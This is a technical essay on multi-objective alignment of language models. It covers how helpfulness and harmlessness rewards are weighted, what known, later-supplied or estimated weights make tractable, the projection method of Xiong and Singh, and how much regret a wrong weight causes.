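# Known and unknown objective weights in multi-objective alignment: what each makes tractable and what can be guaranteed

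## What objective weights are, and three ways of not knowing them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way to turn a language model that merely continues text into an assistant that answers people well. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score high. The simplest version uses a single score, but developers usually want several qualities, some of which conflict. Multi-objective alignment keeps a separate score for each quality and combines the scores using weights, which set how much each quality counts.

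Most methods in this field assume that the objective weights are known. Xiong and Singh (2025) say in *Projection Optimization* that this assumption simplifies the problem, and that the weights are usually unknown in real applications. If both claims are true, much of the theory covers a case that seldom arises in practice. Checking them requires some definitions, because "unknown" can mean several different things.

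### An assistant with two scores

The developers of a chat assistant might score it on helpfulness and harmlessness. This pair is a common test case. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset alone holds nearly 170,000 human preference entries on the two, according to *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025). The two qualities also conflict. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained scoring models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both together, and the models trained on both frequently did worse than the single-purpose ones.

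Each quality is an *objective*, and each objective i has its own *reward function* r_i, which gives every response a number between 0 and some maximum B. Suppose B is 10 and a user asks how to pick a door lock. A flat refusal might score 2 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, while a full answer might score 8 and 4. The *policy* π, here the language model, assigns a probability to each possible response. If it refuses with probability 0.7 and answers with probability 0.3, its expected rewards on this prompt are 3.8 and 7.5. Averaging these expected rewards over all prompts gives the *reward vector* J(π), which has one entry per objective.

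Now suppose training could produce any of four policies (the numbers are invented). The last three columns give each policy's value under different weights, with the helpfulness weight listed first.

| Policy | J(π) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weights (0.8, 0.2) | Weights (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | (8, 3) | 5.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Balanced | (6, 6) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cautious | (2, 8) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
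| Muddled | (5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The *weights* α_1 and α_2 are non-negative and sum to one. *Linear aggregation* multiplies each expected reward by its weight and adds the results, so with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the eager policy scores 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. Eager scores highest when helpfulness has more than 0.6 of the weight, cautious when it has less than a third, and balanced in between. Muddled never scores highest, since balanced beats it on both objectives. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy beats it on one objective without losing on another, and all of these policies except muddled are Pareto-optimal. We can therefore rule out muddled without knowing the weights, and need them only to choose among the other three.

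*Regret* is how much less the chosen policy is worth, by the true weights, than the best available policy. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5 but the developers train with 0.8 and 0.2, they get the eager policy. By the true weights, that policy is worth 5.5 and the best one is worth 6, so the regret is 0.5.

Almost every formula also includes a *KL penalty*, which developers usually subtract from the reward to discourage the policy from moving away from a reference model π_ref. The reference is normally the model as it stood before this round of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures roughly how much more probable the policy makes its own responses than the reference does, on a log scale. If the policy always gives one particular reply to a prompt, and the reference gives that reply probability 1/8, the divergence on that prompt is ln 8, about 2.08.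 At β = 0.1, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.21.

For a sense of what weights do to actual text, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) prints the replies of two small models to the same sexually explicit request. The one with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refuses outright. The one with equal weights also declines the explicit version, but then offers a milder romantic scene instead. (That's a single prompt, so it illustrates the effect without measuring it.)

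### A weight has units

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective's value adds to the total, so a weight of 0.8 does not mean that the objective is 80% of what matters. In its mining example, the objectives are kilos of different minerals, and the weights are the current prices per kilo, rescaled to sum to one. Measuring one mineral in grams instead divides its price per unit by a thousand.

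The assistant's scores work the same way. Suppose a new helpfulness model gives exactly the old scores times two. The eager policy now stands at (16, 3) and the balanced one at (12, 6), although neither the assistant nor its users have changed. Equal weights now give eager 9.5 and balanced 9, so developers who leave their 0.5 and 0.5 alone end up with a different assistant. To keep the old trade-off they must halve the weight on helpfulness relative to harmlessness, from 1:1 to 1:2, which comes to 1/3 and 2/3 once the weights sum to one again. (Strictly, β has to move too. The weighted total is now 4/3 of what it was, so the same β would restrain the policy less.)

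*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that any monotone transformation of a learned reward still steers the model towards outputs people prefer, so knowing which outputs people prefer doesn't fix the reward's scale. The usual fitting method does fix one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward. A gap of 1 means they pick the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. One unit of reward therefore measures how consistently people agree, which has no obvious connection with how much the quality matters. If annotators find harm easy to spot but disagree about what is helpful, the harmlessness rewards will be more spread out, and equal weights will favour harmlessness.

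Comparisons only reveal differences in reward, so they also leave the zero point undetermined. Shifting the zero point doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total, but it can change the ranking under the nonlinear combinations that Xiong and Singh study. They therefore fix the zero point by assuming that each objective's expected reward under some known baseline policy equals a known constant.

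Training algorithms can also introduce scale effects. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's spread. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward accounts for about 91% of the quantity used to compute that divisor, mostly because of its large scale. This division leaves the relative weights unchanged, but the size of the training signal then depends on whichever reward has the biggest numbers. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each reward separately before adding them up, so stretching or shifting a reward doesn't change how responses are ranked. This also changes what a weight means, because each reward is now measured in units of its spread among the sampled responses, and that spread can change during training.

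A harmlessness weight of 0.8 represents the same trade-off in two papers only if both teams used the same reward models on the same scale.

### Who knows the weights, and when

Weights are *known* if somebody has stated them before training starts. For example, developers might set two weights to 0.5 each, train once, and release one policy. The experiments in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* start the two rewards at one half each, which is a reasonable convention but not evidence of what any user wants. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, object to fixing weights this way in general. They argue that an engineer who does so is making assumptions about the preferences of the people who ought to decide, and is also guessing how the weights will change behaviour.

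*Weights supplied later* are unknown during training, but someone states them exactly afterwards. For example, one user might set a slider to 0.8 for helpfulness and another might set it to 0.3. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes this as adapting to user-specified weights at test time without retraining. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) defines multi-objective alignment this way: one policy takes the weight vector as an input alongside the text, and its value to a user with weights α is the weighted sum of J(π). Training a separate policy for each of N weight vectors would require N training runs and storing N copies of the model. N can get large quickly. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), for example, plots an assistant with three objectives, including humour, at 13 weightings.

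The timing matters because training tends to fix the objective weights in the model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that when two weightings have different best responses and the KL penalty is small enough, a model trained for one weighting is strictly worse under the other than a design that waits and selects responses using the weights actually in force.

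*Estimated weights* are weights that nobody states, either because there is no slider for setting them or because the user wouldn't know where to put it. Developers have to infer them from what people choose. Xiong and Singh infer them from which objective people single out when they compare two responses. The result is an estimate α̂, which developers may never be able to check against the true α.

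The best-known classification, from Roijers and colleagues, only partly matches these three states. Its scenarios are called known weights, unknown weights and decision support. Their example of unknown weights is a public transport system that trades commuters' time against pollution, where pollution costs money through credits whose market price fluctuates. Working out a new plan every day may be infeasible, so the planners compute in advance a set of plans that contains a best one for any price (a coverage set), then choose from it once they know the price. *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* (Whiteson and Roijers, 2016) describes such weights as known in the execution phase but not in the planning phase. In the terms used above, they are weights supplied later. Taking "unknown weights" in that literature to mean weights that nobody ever learns would make its results seem to cover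 much more than they do.

Decision support is the scenario in which the weights stay unstated. If a new train line would block a beautiful view, the designer may be unable to put a price on the view. But Roijers and colleagues don't go on to estimate the price. The users look through a set of finished plans and pick one, on the grounds that choosing among actual alternatives is easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. So decision support starts from the same ignorance as estimated weights and deals with it differently. The nearest match came later, when Hayes and colleagues widened the list to six scenarios. In their "interactive decision support", the system asks the user to rank candidate solutions while it is still learning, and ends with a single policy. (They also renamed unknown weights the "unknown utility function" scenario, which helps a little.)

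There is also a mismatch over known weights. Roijers and colleagues count them among the scenarios that may need multi-objective methods, because combining the objectives nonlinearly can leave a hard problem even when everyone agrees on the weights. This difficulty disappears only when the combination is linear, which Whiteson and Roijers mark as the only case in the taxonomy that requires no multi-objective methods.

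### Unknown rewards and unknown forms

Not knowing the weights is also different from not knowing the rewards. Some work infers how one user weights objectives whose rewards are known. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) contrast this with their own problem, where the rewards must be inferred from people's comparisons. Their set-up has weights at two levels. Each teacher has a profile that combines, say, forward velocity, jump height and energy cost into a single utility, and a second set of weights trades the teachers off against one another. The method does not learn the second set from feedback; it trains a range of policies and lets people choose among them.

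The two levels are hard to separate for the chat assistant. Xiong and Singh treat each objective's reward as fixed across groups of users and put everything subjective into the weights. But if the harmlessness scores come from annotators who care a lot about privacy and hardly at all about profanity, the harmlessness reward already contains weights that nobody wrote down, and no choice of α_1 and α_2 can change them.

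The form of the combination may also be unknown. Xiong and Singh allow p-norm aggregation, (Σ α_i r_i^p)^(1/p) with p at most 1. Setting p = 1 gives the weighted sum, and lower values give more influence to the objective with the lowest reward. Suppose a user tries both assistants and chooses balanced over eager. If she combines the two expected rewards as a weighted sum, her weight on helpfulness can't be above 0.6. If she combines them with p = −1, she would make the same choice at a weight of 0.7, because eager then comes to about 5.3 and balanced to 6. Her choice alone doesn't show which form she uses. Some choices don't fit a weighted sum with any weights. Whiteson and Roijers give three mining options worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). An owner who picks the last can't be using a weighted sum, because it always comes to 1 and one of the others always reaches at least 1.5. Xiong and Singh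 say that both α and p can be learned from data, though their algorithm for estimating α takes p as given.

There may also be no weights to find. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier work by how it handles the weighting: the system supplies one with the question, people judge one objective at a time, or the expert applies an unknown weighting before answering. The paper assumes none of these. It lets the expert answer "incomparable" when each option is better on a different objective, and treats that as a rational answer rather than noise. Anyone who estimates weights assumes that people have a trade-off in mind, even if they can't state it.

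Xiong and Singh claim that known weights simplify the problem but that the weights are usually unknown. The first part is clearest for linear aggregation, where a closed-form solution exists; for p below 1, much of their paper is devoted to recovering that simplicity. They give no evidence for the second part, and given their remedy, "unknown" must mean that nobody states the weights, since a user who could set them with a slider would not need them estimated. Their own comparison on harmlessness and helpfulness uses stated weights, five pairs from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), so their case for handling unstated weights rests on their theorems.

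## What known weights make easy

If the developers have stated the weights and combine the objectives linearly, training on several objectives is no harder than training on one. They want to maximise Σ α_i J_i(π), a weighted sum of averages. That equals the average of the weighted sum, so they can give each response a single score, r_α = Σ α_i r_i, and maximise its average with the same training code they would use for a single objective. In the lock-picking example with equal weights, the refusal (2 for helpfulness, 9 for harmlessness) scores 5.5 and the full answer (8 and 4) scores 6.

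According to Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé, in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the weighted sum is by far the most common approach because it lets people use existing single-objective techniques. For language models, that often means proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so r_α also lies between 0 and B, and any theoretical guarantee for learning from one reward in that range applies to it.

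The argument needs stated weights to compute r_α, accurate reward functions, and linearity. Linearity matters because a nonlinear score can favor different policies depending on whether we apply it to single responses or to expected rewards. Suppose only the lowest reward counts, which is the limit of the p-norm as p goes to −∞. The refusal then scores 2 and the full answer 4, so a policy that gives each half the time scores 3 on average. But its expected rewards are 5 and 6.5, and the lower of those is 5. Always answering is therefore best if we score single responses, but mixing is better if we score expected rewards. Although Xiong and Singh introduce the p-norm as a score for single responses, their algorithms optimize the p-norm of expected rewards.

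### An explicit formula for the best policy

Linearity also gives a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For a single prompt, the developers want to maximise

Σ_y π(y) r_α(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Define a candidate policy π_α(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r_α(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r_α(y) = β ln(π_α(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the expression above, the reference policy cancels and leaves

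β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_α).

The first part doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π_α are the same, so π_α is the unique best policy. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the weighted reward. A smaller β makes the factor more extreme.

So far this works for any single reward. The weighted sum matters for the next step. Training on objective i alone gives π_i ∝ π_ref exp(r_i/β). Raise each π_i to the power α_i and multiply them together. The exponents add up to r_α/β, and the powers of π_ref add up to one because the weights do. Therefore

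π_α ∝ Π π_i^(α_i).

Anyone who has one trained policy per objective can compute the best policy for any weights without using the rewards, provided that all the policies started from the same reference model and used the same β.

The lock-picking prompt gives a numerical example, with β = 2 and a reference model that is equally likely to refuse or answer. Training on helpfulness alone gives odds of answering of e^((8−2)/2) = 20.1 to 1, a probability of 95.3%. Training on harmlessness alone gives odds of e^((4−9)/2) = 0.082 to 1, or 7.6%. With equal weights, the product rule takes the square root of 20.1 × 0.082, which is 1.28, so the combined policy answers 56.2% of the time. Training directly on the weighted scores, 6 for answering and 5.5 for refusing, gives odds of e^(0.5/2), which is also 1.28. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, both methods give an 87% probability of answering.

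*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* turns this rule into a method called multi-objective decoding. The product rule describes whole responses, and normalising it exactly would mean going through every possible response, so the method approximates it one token at a time. For each candidate next token, it takes each model's probability for the text so far plus that token, raises it to that model's weight, and multiplies the results. It then picks the token with the highest product. The paper lists this approximation among its limitations. The models must share a tokenizer and all be in memory at once.

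The approximation seems to hold up fairly well. On a summarisation task with two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained for quality and one for faithfulness, the combined models generally matched or beat models trained afresh for each of eleven weightings. Retraining did better when the objectives were harmlessness and humour. (The rule also runs with negative weights, which fall outside the definition used here. Moving from weights of 1 and 0 on helpfulness and harmlessness to 5 and −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. A model trained to be harmless evidently contains what someone would need to do the reverse.)

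The KL penalty is essential here, although developers originally added it for other reasons. The same paper gives an example with four responses, no penalty, and rewards between −1 and 1. The first response scores 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, and the second does the opposite. Of the third and fourth responses, one scores ½ on both objectives and the other scores 0 on both. Training on either objective alone produces a policy that always gives the response with the highest score on that objective. With equal weights, the best choice is the response that scores ½ on both, but the two trained policies are the same whether that is the third or the fourth, so no rule for combining them can identify it. With the penalty, every response keeps some probability, and the ratio π_i/π_ref determines its reward up to a constant.

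The product rule also assumes that each π_i is optimal for its own objective, and real training stops short of that. The paper bounds the resulting loss. If every response's log-probability is within L of its optimal value, and the reference model's divergence from each trained or optimal policy is at most C, the combined policy loses at most 2 exp(C) × L. "Every response" is a demanding condition. A response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, so errors of 0.01 per token in the same direction add up to 2 over 200 tokens, which makes the bound at least 4. (The derivation above gives a tighter one. The loss is β times the divergence between the combined policy and π_α, and that divergence can't exceed 2L, so the loss is at most 2βL. At β = 0.1 that is 0.4.)

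### When the combination is not a weighted sum

In the next case the weights are still known, but p = 0.5. With equal weights, the full answer scores (½√8 + ½√4)² = 5.83 and the refusal scores 4.87. The best policy is still π_ref exp(r/β), normalised, and it answers 61.7% of the time. The product rule still gives 56.2%, because the exponential of a p-norm doesn't split into one factor per objective. Exponents of 0.54 and 0.46 would give 61.7% on this prompt, but other prompts would need different exponents.

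Developers could train directly on the nonlinear score, but they would have to retrain whenever the weights or p changed, and the training can be fragile. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several attempts to use nonlinear combinations in PPO, which keeps training stable by clipping each update so that the policy doesn't move too far. The nonlinear combinations consistently broke the assumptions behind the clipping and made performance worse. One of them smoothly emphasised whichever objective was doing worst, which is similar to using a low p.

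Xiong and Singh avoid this by solving a series of linear problems, which works because their objective depends on expected rewards. Policies can randomise, so the best policy for a p-norm of expected rewards is also the best policy for some weighted sum of them. The weights in that sum usually differ from α and have to be found.

They first define a *target set* of all nonnegative reward vectors z for which (Σ α_i z_i^p)^(1/p) is at least a required level c. The stated weights α_i determine its shape. For p at most 1 the set is convex, so every point outside it has a single nearest point inside. They also subtract the KL penalty from each entry of a policy's reward vector.

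1. Pick some linear weights and find the best policy for them.
2. Estimate that policy's reward vector and average it with the vectors from all earlier rounds.
3. Find the point in the target set nearest to this average.
4. Take the direction from the average to that point, rescale its entries to sum to one, and use them as the next round's linear weights.
5. After T rounds, return a policy that picks one of the T policies at random each time it responds.

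The four invented assistants from earlier make the steps concrete. Leave out the KL penalty, set p = −∞, and require an expected reward of at least 6 on both objectives. (At p = −∞ the stated weights drop out, which keeps the geometry simple. At p = 0.5 the edge of the target set would be a curve that depends on α.)

| Round | Linear weights | Best policy | Average reward vector so far | Distance to target set |
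|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | Eager | (8.00, 3.00) | 3.00 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | Cautious | (5.00, 5.50) | 1.12 |
| 3 | (0.67, 0.33) | Eager | (6.00, 4.67) | 1.33 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | Cautious | (5.00, 5.50) | 1.12 |
| 5 | (0.67, 0.33) | Eager | (5.60, 5.00) | 1.08 |
| 6 | (0.29, 0.71) | Cautious | (5.00, 5.50) | 1.12 |
| 7 | (0.67, 0.33) | Eager | (5.43, 5.14) | 1.03 |
| 8 | (0.40, 0.60) | Balanced | (5.50, 5.25) | 0.90 |

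After round 1, helpfulness is already above 6 and harmlessness is 3 short, so the next round puts all the weight on harmlessness. The method overshoots back and forth for a while, then settles on weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which nobody had stated. The balanced policy is best for those weights, so the method picks it in every later round, and the distance shrinks to about 0.1 by round 72.

For p = 1 and a high enough c, the direction is always α, so the method reduces to ordinary training on a weighted sum. For lower p, developers need c as well as α, and Xiong and Singh suggest asking people for it or tuning it. If c is the highest level any policy can reach, minimising the distance to the target set is the same as maximising the p-norm. Xiong and Singh bound the effect of a wrong c only for p = −∞, where, with two objectives, an error of 0.1 in c lowers the worst objective's expected reward,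 net of the penalty, by at most 0.24.

### What Xiong and Singh prove with the weights given

Their Theorem 5.1 covers the offline case, in which developers have already collected M comparisons for each objective. The target set, and therefore α, p and c, is an input. Let D(π) be the distance from the policy's true reward vector to the target set. With high probability, the returned policy's distance exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most

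(m^(3/2) √d / √M) × (a coverage factor) + (B √m / √T),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here m is the number of objectives and d is the number of features in the reward model, since the theorem assumes that each reward is a linear function of known features.

The part with T is the error from stopping early. It comes from the averaging in the loop, not from the data, and running four times as many rounds halves it. The part with M comes from errors in the learned rewards. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves it if the coverage factor stays the same, but running more rounds doesn't reduce it.

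The coverage factor depends on how varied the comparisons are. For each objective, Xiong and Singh look at how the features differ between the preferred and rejected responses, and find the combination of features that varies least across the dataset. The less it varies, the larger the factor. For example, if the harmlessness comparisons never include a pair that differs on privacy, the data cannot show how much privacy matters to harmlessness, and more comparisons of the same kind won't help. The bound then grows with M, because the proof divides by the square of the smallest variation plus 1/M.

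The factor also depends on e^(B′), where B′ limits the size of the reward model's parameters. With rewards up to 10, B′ must be at least 10, so e^(B′) is at least 22,000. The theorem therefore shows how the error shrinks as data and rounds increase, but doesn't give a number that a developer could use. Only the online version, Theorem 5.4, includes a term for weight error.

### The experiments

To test the method, Xiong and Singh fine-tuned the language model LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data to get a reference model. They then trained one policy each for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour from this model, using PPO and off-the-shelf reward models. They ran the projection loop for seven rounds, used multi-objective decoding to solve each linear problem, and estimated each reward vector from 100 training samples.

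This practical version projects the latest reward vector and averages the directions, whereas the algorithm in Theorem 5.1 averages the reward vectors. Xiong and Singh say this change gives more stable results. It also means that each round runs a single product of the trained policies with averaged weights. However, Theorem 5.1 doesn't cover the practical version.

The table shows distances to the target set for p = 0.5, so lower is better. The harmlessness weight comes first.

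| Stated weights | Harmless and helpful: projection | Harmless and helpful: multi-objective decoding | Harmless and humorous: projection | Harmless and humorous: multi-objective decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.396 |

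Both methods combine the same kind of single-objective policies by the same rule, so the difference in their results should come from the weights. Plain multi-objective decoding presumably used the stated weights, which are correct for a weighted sum but not for p = 0.5. Switching to the weights found by projection helps a lot on harmlessness and helpfulness, where it cuts the distance from 1.137 to 0.184 at stated weights of 0.9 and 0.1. On harmlessness and humour, the two methods differ by 0.006 or less in three of the five rows, and multi-objective decoding is slightly ahead in one of those three. I would treat all three as ties, because the paper gives one number per setting with no spread across runs.

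Projection also came closer to the target in all ten settings than either averaging the trained models' parameters or training directly on the p-norm reward. Direct training did badly, with distances of up to 2.4, though the comparison may be a little unfair to it. The p-norm needs non-negative rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced negative rewards with zero, which they suspect left the model with no gradient to learn from.

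For p = −∞, the paper compares projection with max-min RLHF, which trains directly on the worst objective, and claims better results for projection. But each method wins on one pair of objectives. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two rewards is 0.034 for projection and −0.135 for max-min. On harmlessness and humour, it is 1.097 for projection and 1.146 for max-min. Results are also mixed when one policy has to satisfy two groups of users, one with p = 0.5 and the other with p = −∞. Projection came closer to the shared target than a max-min variant in seven of ten settings.

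*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) offers an alternative to projection for choosing temporary weights for the worst-off objective. It recomputes worst-case weights for each block of text during generation, which adds less than 4.5% to the response time of comparable decoding methods. In a test with up to ten objectives, it consistently achieved a better worst-case reward than equal weights, although both methods got worse as the number of objectives grew.

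Xiong and Singh's results are decent evidence that projection works for nonlinear combinations of objectives when the weights are known, at least for harmlessness and helpfulness.

### What knowing the weights leaves unsolved

Knowing the exact weights does not correct errors in the learned rewards. If the weighted sum of the learned rewards is 0.2 too high for one response, the closed-form policy's odds of choosing it over a correctly scored response are e^(0.2/β) times what they would be with correct rewards. At β = 0.1, they are about 7.4 times as high.

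The weights can also fail to single out a policy. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example with two actions, worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) on two objectives. Randomising between them can reach any point on the line segment joining these values, and all of those points are Pareto-optimal. They are all worth 0.5 under equal weights, while under any other weights the best policy always takes just one of the actions, so a user who wants a 60–40 mix can't ask for it by stating weights.

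A KL penalty breaks the tie arbitrarily. With equal weights, the two actions have the same weighted reward, so the best policy is the reference model. Small changes in the weights then have large effects. If β = 0.01 and the reference model gives each action a 50% probability, raising the first objective's weight from 0.50 to 0.52 raises the second action's probability to 92%. Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its best achievable value. In their example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the point (0.6, 0.4), and other weights give other points on the line.

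Control is commonly uneven even without perfectly flat stretches. Van Moffaert and colleagues tested a problem with ten Pareto-optimal policies, in which a submarine trades travel time against the value of the treasure it finds. When they swept through the weights, one policy was best over a large part of the range and the others only over small parts. *SURF* (2026) treats this as a geometric bias of weighted sums and adjusts the weights so that repeated runs spread evenly over the Pareto-optimal outcomes.

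He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, object that the choice of weights is often subjective and strongly affects the result. Their method recomputes the weights during training. Loosely, it credits each action with the smallest of its benefits across the objectives, and gives no credit unless the action benefits every objective. They prove that training converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted combination of the objectives' gradients is zero. Pareto-stationarity is necessary for Pareto-optimality but doesn't guarantee it. The method also removes the user's say in the trade-off. *SURF* notes that gradient-based methods of this kind typically return one such point per run, and nobody specifies which.

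The best-known objection to weighted sums is that they miss some Pareto-optimal policies. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) compares maximising a weighted sum to sliding a straight line across the set of achievable reward vectors until it touches the outer edge. A straight line can never touch the bottom of a dent, such as the one at (1, 1) in the earlier example of three mining options worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1).

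Whether this affects language models depends on which policies are available. If the mine owner can toss a coin between the first two options, she gets (1.5, 1.5) on average, so (1, 1) is no longer Pareto-optimal. Qiu and colleagues prove the general version for problems with finitely many states and actions. The policies that maximise some weighted sum with all weights positive are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones when policies can randomise, but some Pareto-optimal policies maximise no weighted sum when policies must be deterministic.

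Language models do randomise, so I think papers that state the objection without this condition overstate it. But a model of fixed size may have no parameter setting that reproduces a mixture of two others, and then dents can come back. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) finds such a dent in networks that share limited capacity among several prediction tasks, where no weighted sum reaches a particular balanced Pareto-optimal solution. With enough capacity, the network fits every task and the problem goes away. Adding capacity wouldn't solve it for helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict however large the model is. Developers can still get mixtures by keeping several models and choosing one at random for each response, as the policy in Theorem 5.1 does.

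*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) repeats the geometric objection and adds one that randomising doesn't resolve. A weighted sum lets a gain on one objective offset a loss on another at a fixed rate, so enough helpfulness can offset any amount of harm. No finite rate can represent the view that certain harms are never worth it. The paper recommends hard constraints or a strict order of priority for such cases.

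## How much a wrong weight costs

Suppose a weighted sum is the right way to combine the objectives, but the developers train with weights α̂ when the user's true weights are α. The resulting loss to the user depends on the size of the error, which policies are available, and how strong the KL penalty is, so the same error can cause no loss in one case and a large loss in another.

The bounds derived here are direct calculations. Published theorems of the same form mostly concern errors in rewards or costs, but they also apply here because a wrong weight causes a particular kind of error in the combined reward.

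### The best achievable value is convex

Suppose there are three policies with rewards between 0 and 1 (so B = 1) and no KL penalty. The weight on helpfulness is a, and the weight on harmlessness is 1 − a.

| Policy | J(π) | Value at weight a | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.2 + 0.7a | a is above 0.571 |
| Even | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | a is between 0.375 and 0.571 |
| Guarded | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 − 0.8a | a is below 0.375 |

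Let V(α) be the largest value of α·J(π) over all policies π, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Each policy's value is a straight line in α, and V(α) is the height of the highest line at α.

This makes V convex, meaning that its value halfway between two weightings is never more than the average of its values at the two. The policy that is best at the halfway point has a value there equal to the average of its values at the two ends, and V is at least as high as that policy's value at each end. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* uses the same argument to show that the value of a decision is convex in the decision maker's beliefs. V is still convex with a KL penalty, because the penalty lowers each policy's line by an amount that doesn't depend on the weights.

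Convexity means that knowing the weights can only help. Suppose the true a is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8. Developers who know a will choose the guarded policy at 0.3 (worth 0.66) and the open policy at 0.8 (worth 0.76), for an average of 0.71. Developers who don't know a should choose the even policy, which is best at the average weight of 0.55 and is worth 0.6. Knowing the weight therefore adds 0.11 on average.

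Training with α̂ gives the policy whose line touches V at α̂. The regret is how far, if at all, that line lies below V at the true weights.

### A bound proportional to the error

The first bound takes three lines:

regret = α·J(π_α) − α·J(π_α̂)

= (α − α̂)·(J(π_α) − J(π_α̂)) + α̂·(J(π_α) − J(π_α̂))

≤ (α − α̂)·(J(π_α) − J(π_α̂)).

The last step drops a term that cannot be positive, because π_α̂ is the best policy for α̂. Rewards lie between 0 and B, so the two reward vectors differ by at most B in each entry. Regret is therefore at most B‖α − α̂‖₁, where ‖α − α̂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute errors in the weights. With two objectives, an error of 0.05 in one weight means an equally large error in the other, so the sum is 0.1. The same proof works with a KL penalty if we subtract each policy's penalty from its value throughout.

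Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove a close counterpart. Their decision maker estimates the coefficients of a linear cost, then picks the decision with the lowest estimated cost. Average regret is at most twice the average estimation error times a bound on the size of the decisions. Here, the weights play the part of the coefficients and the reward vector plays the part of the decision. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) has the counterpart for language models with a penalty. It bounds the loss from a wrong reward by the error in the reward times the resulting change in the policy, summed over responses. (Its version of this result puts the two policies in the KL divergence the other way round.)

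No smaller multiple of ‖α − α̂‖₁ would bound the loss for every set of policies. If the only two policies are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true first weight is 0.6 but the estimate is just under 0.5, the developers choose the second policy and lose 0.2, which is barely below the bound.

The bound is also in the same units as the rewards. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and each of two weights is off by 0.05, the bound guarantees only that the loss is at most one point.

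### Switching points

In the three-policy example, suppose the true weight on helpfulness is 0.55, so even is the best policy.

| Estimate | Policy chosen | Regret | Bound using the reward vectors | Bound B‖α − α̂‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Even | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | Open | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | Guarded | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | Open | 0.015 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The estimates 0.50 and 0.60 both miss the true weight by 0.05, but only 0.60 causes regret, because it is above the *switching point* of 0.571, where open overtakes even. Regret jumps to 0.015 there and stays the same for any higher estimate. An estimate that is too low causes no regret down to 0.375, but below that, regret jumps to 0.14. An estimate of 0.37, which is off by 0.18, therefore causes more than nine times as much regret as an estimate of 0.95, which is off by 0.40.

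The height of each jump is the distance from the true weight to the switching point, times the rate at which the two policies' values separate. The height is 0.175 × 0.8 = 0.14 for guarded and about 0.021 × 0.7 = 0.015 for open. If the true weight is close to a switching point, a small error can cross it, but crossing it loses little value because the two policies are almost equally good there.

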